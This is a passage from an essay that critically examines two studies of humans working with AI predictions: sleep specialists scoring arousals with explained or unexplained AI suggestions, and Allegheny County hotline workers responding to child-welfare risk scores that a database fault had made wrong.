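The researchers report that explanations improved performance on individual arousals by about 18 percent on average, and by about 30 percent in quality checks. The basis of these figures is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked arousals that are real) and recall (the share of real arousals that someone marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

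A perfect scorer gets an F1 score of 1. Kraft and colleagues divided the F1 score that scorers reached with the AI's help by the AI's own F1 score on the same recording. They reported gains in this ratio, not in F1 itself.

| Condition | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check, explained | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Quality check, unexplained | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, explained | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
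| From the start, unexplained | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

In quality checks, the ratio was 30 percent higher with explanations (95 percent interval 20 to 40 percent, p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests). About half of this increase came from the scorers, whose F1 score was 13 percent higher. The rest came from the AI, which did worse on the recording used for the explained condition. When scorers had help from the start, their F1 score was lower with explanations, but the ratio was still 8 percent higher, a non-significant difference. Across all four conditions, the scorers' F1 scores were only about 3 percent higher with explanations, and nearly all of the remaining increase in the ratio came from the AI's weaker performance.

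The researchers sensibly divided by the AI's score, because people who get worse suggestions will tend to do worse, and it would be unfair to blame the display for that. But the correction goes too far if scorers rely only partly on the AI. Scorers who ignored it completely and got 0.56 on every recording would have a ratio of 0.86 on recordings where the AI gets 0.65, and a ratio of 0.75 where the AI gets 0.75. The first ratio is 15 percent higher, even though nothing on the screen affected their scoring.

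All eight scorers used the same recording for a given condition, so any difference between recordings becomes part of the apparent effect of the display. To separate the two, half of the scorers would have to see explanations with the recordings that the other half scored without them. Varying the order of the conditions, as the researchers did, does not solve this problem, nor would recruiting more scorers.

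A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean that people caught the AI's errors. Kraft and colleagues caution that the ratio measures how close people's corrections stay to the AI's proposals, which may reflect trust or compliance rather than improvement. In the apartment experiments, people's mistake with apartment 12 was staying too close to the model's prediction.

### Which arousals are real?

Checking a scorer for errors requires a correct answer, but sleep specialists often disagree about arousals. The F1 scores in the table use labels from the dataset the researchers trained the AI on, in which one expert labeled each recording. By these labels, scorers improved from 0.42 alone to 0.56 with the AI's help (p = 0.012), and the AI alone reached 0.70. But an AI trained to imitate certain labels will naturally lead people toward them, whether or not the labels are correct.

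The researchers therefore also built a consensus from the unaided work of all eight scorers and the dataset's expert, on the two recordings used for quality checks. Against this consensus, scorers averaged 0.57 both with and without the AI (p = 0.92). With the AI, each scorer found about 13 more real arousals but also marked about 34 more false ones. The researchers had tuned the AI to miss few arousals, even if that meant many false alarms, and they conclude that scorers could not reliably tell its correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

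This is the study's most direct evidence on catching errors, but it combines checks made with and without explanations. The researchers also built the consensus from unaided scoring, so it slightly favors that scoring. The nine experts agreed only a little more often than chance, so accepting a doubtful suggestion may not be a mistake.

Doctors usually base decisions on the number of arousals per hour, not on individual arousals. Explanations did not significantly affect how much more accurate scorers' counts were than the AI's (p = 0.18) or whether scorers counted too many or too few (p = 0.60). In quality checks, scorers can be compared with their own unaided work on the same recording, which avoids the problem of unequal recordings. Their count accuracy, on a measure where 1 is perfect, improved by 0.10 with explanations and by 0.05 without them. Neither improvement was significant, but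 with eight people the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

Scorers also took longer when they had explanations. The median quality check lasted 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. When scorers had help from the start, the medians were 36 and 18 minutes. The researchers required scorers to engage with the explanations, so some of any benefit may have come from looking longer at each suggestion. Researchers could measure this effect by adding a group that spends the same extra time without explanations.

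Scorers preferred the explained version and rated their trust in it at 8.8 out of ten, compared with 7.3 for the unexplained version and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. All eight said the explanations helped them check suggestions. But one of the most enthusiastic scorers said the AI marked 95 percent of arousals correctly. By the consensus standard, this scorer had 156 false arousals before the quality checks and 236 after. When given unexplained suggestions from the start, the same scorer reviewed only those suggestions and skipped the rest of the recording. This worked well by the dataset's labels because the AI happened to perform well on that recording.

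### A fault in a child-welfare score

The sleep scorers and the AI worked from the same recordings, but workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had information that their model had lost. These workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and since August 2016 a computer tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what the workers did while a technical fault made some of the scores wrong.

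The tool uses one model to predict whether a child will be removed from home and another to predict whether someone will report the child again. It shows the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, although a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

The scores depend on records such as a family's earlier contact with child services, the courts and public welfare. Because of the fault, database queries sometimes returned zero where the records contained a different value. The model could therefore score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or close, but some were far off.

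De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with those the workers had seen. They analyzed 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. They grouped reports by displayed score and checked whether workers treated them differently depending on the recalculated score. If workers simply followed the displayed score, two reports that both showed a 12 would be equally likely to lead to an investigation, even if one should have shown a 19.

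Workers treated reports with wrong scores differently. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They chose to investigate 66 percent of all reports marked as mandatory, but 57 percent of those the tool had marked by mistake.

The pattern was weaker for scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, workers investigated these reports about as often as reports with a correct score. This may be because missing a child in danger seems worse than making an unnecessary visit. A long history that contradicts a low score may also be easier to notice than a lack of evidence in the file for a high one.

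### Did the workers notice that the scores were wrong?

After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent. They had not simply ignored the tool, but this doesn't show that they recognized particular scores as mistakes. A worker may order an investigation because she read about earlier removals in a family's file, without asking why the score is 12. People can improve on a bad prediction by combining it with their own independent judgments, as the bike-rental results also suggest.

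This distinction matters for anyone who wants to credit workers with detecting errors, though it may not matter much to the county, since the child gets a visit either way. The county also did not expect workers to follow every score, because risk was only one reason to investigate. A worker might decline a report with a high score because the county had recently investigated the same family.

The study was retrospective, and the fault did not affect families at random. Queries that wrongly return zero change the scores only of families who have something on record. These families differ from others in many ways, and their files give workers the most to notice, so the workers may have faced errors that were unusually easy to catch.

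Some recalculated scores differed from the displayed scores because the cases had changed, for example when someone else turned out to be the suspected perpetrator. An investigation could uncover such information and raise the recalculated score, so the displayed score could look too low partly because the county had investigated the report. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes to the cases affected scores less than the faulty queries did, but they do not report results for the faulty queries alone.

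Among reports whose recalculated score called for a mandatory investigation, workers chose to investigate 58 percent before the tool existed and 71 percent afterwards. The later rate was about the same whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. A score that is far too low gives workers no reason to investigate, so one might have expected a rate closer to 58 percent for these reports. Perhaps workers were investigating fewer low-risk reports and so had more capacity for these, or perhaps later information raised some of the recalculated scores.

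The outcomes of the investigations support the workers' choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15 percent of the others. This comparison still uses the recalculated score to sort the reports, but not to judge whether a family needed help.

### Knowledge of the model, the field and the case

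| Group | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the field | Facts the model lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment participants with a transparent model | All its coefficients | Little | The number of bedrooms, if the model had two inputs |
| Data scientists | Curves or SHAP charts, and training in how models work | Common sense about incomes | None |
| Sleep scorers with explanations | Estimated influence of each signal, and the AI's confidence | At least four years in sleep diagnostics | Few, since they saw the same recording |
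| Hotline workers | Only the score | Training and practice without the tool | The phone call and the correct records |

The hotline workers knew the least about their model, yet their study has the clearest evidence that people compensated for its errors. This can't prove that outside facts are more useful than knowledge of the model, because the groups' tasks and errors were so different. One reason to expect it is that the ideal user imagined by Guo and colleagues could work out an explanation from the model's inputs X and its prediction Ŷ, but not what a caller said on the phone. Her average score with such outside facts V, R(X, Ŷ, V), can therefore be higher than her score without them, R(X, Ŷ).

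Outside facts help only if people use them. The apartment participants could see the number of bedrooms, yet their prices still contained most of the model's error on apartment 12. Unlike them, the hotline workers knew what the extra facts meant. They had judged such reports from the call and the records before the county introduced a score, whereas few apartment participants had ever priced a home in Manhattan.

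Experts can spot an error from their knowledge of the field, even without extra facts. One sleep scorer was surprised that the AI had marked arousals while the patient was awake, which the official scoring rules do not allow. Another saw explanations that ranked breathing and pulse highest, and wanted the AI to give more weight to brain activity, as the rules do. These explanations seem to have helped the scorer question the whole model, much as the pneumonia curves did. But field knowledge helped little with the many borderline arousals on which the experts disagreed with one another.

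Experts may also gain less from explanations than beginners. Kraft and colleagues describe a 2023 chest X-ray study, led by Susanne Gaube, in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experienced ones. That result concerns correct advice, so it doesn't show who would be better at rejecting a wrong explanation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have either helped or hindered the hotline workers. If the screen had listed the values behind each score, a worker might have spotted a zero where the file contained five earlier reports. But she might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the file, and missed the error. The apartment experiments don't settle this, because everyone in them saw the apartment's features and only the coefficients were hidden from some participants. Unlike a list of input values, coefficients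 can't reveal that a model was given wrong data.

Researchers could test both possibilities by giving hotline workers invented reports, some with faulty inputs, and varying whether the screen lists those inputs. They would also need to record whether workers still open the original files. The test should include newly hired workers, because those in the study had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question the assumption that people who have always worked with a score would behave the same way.
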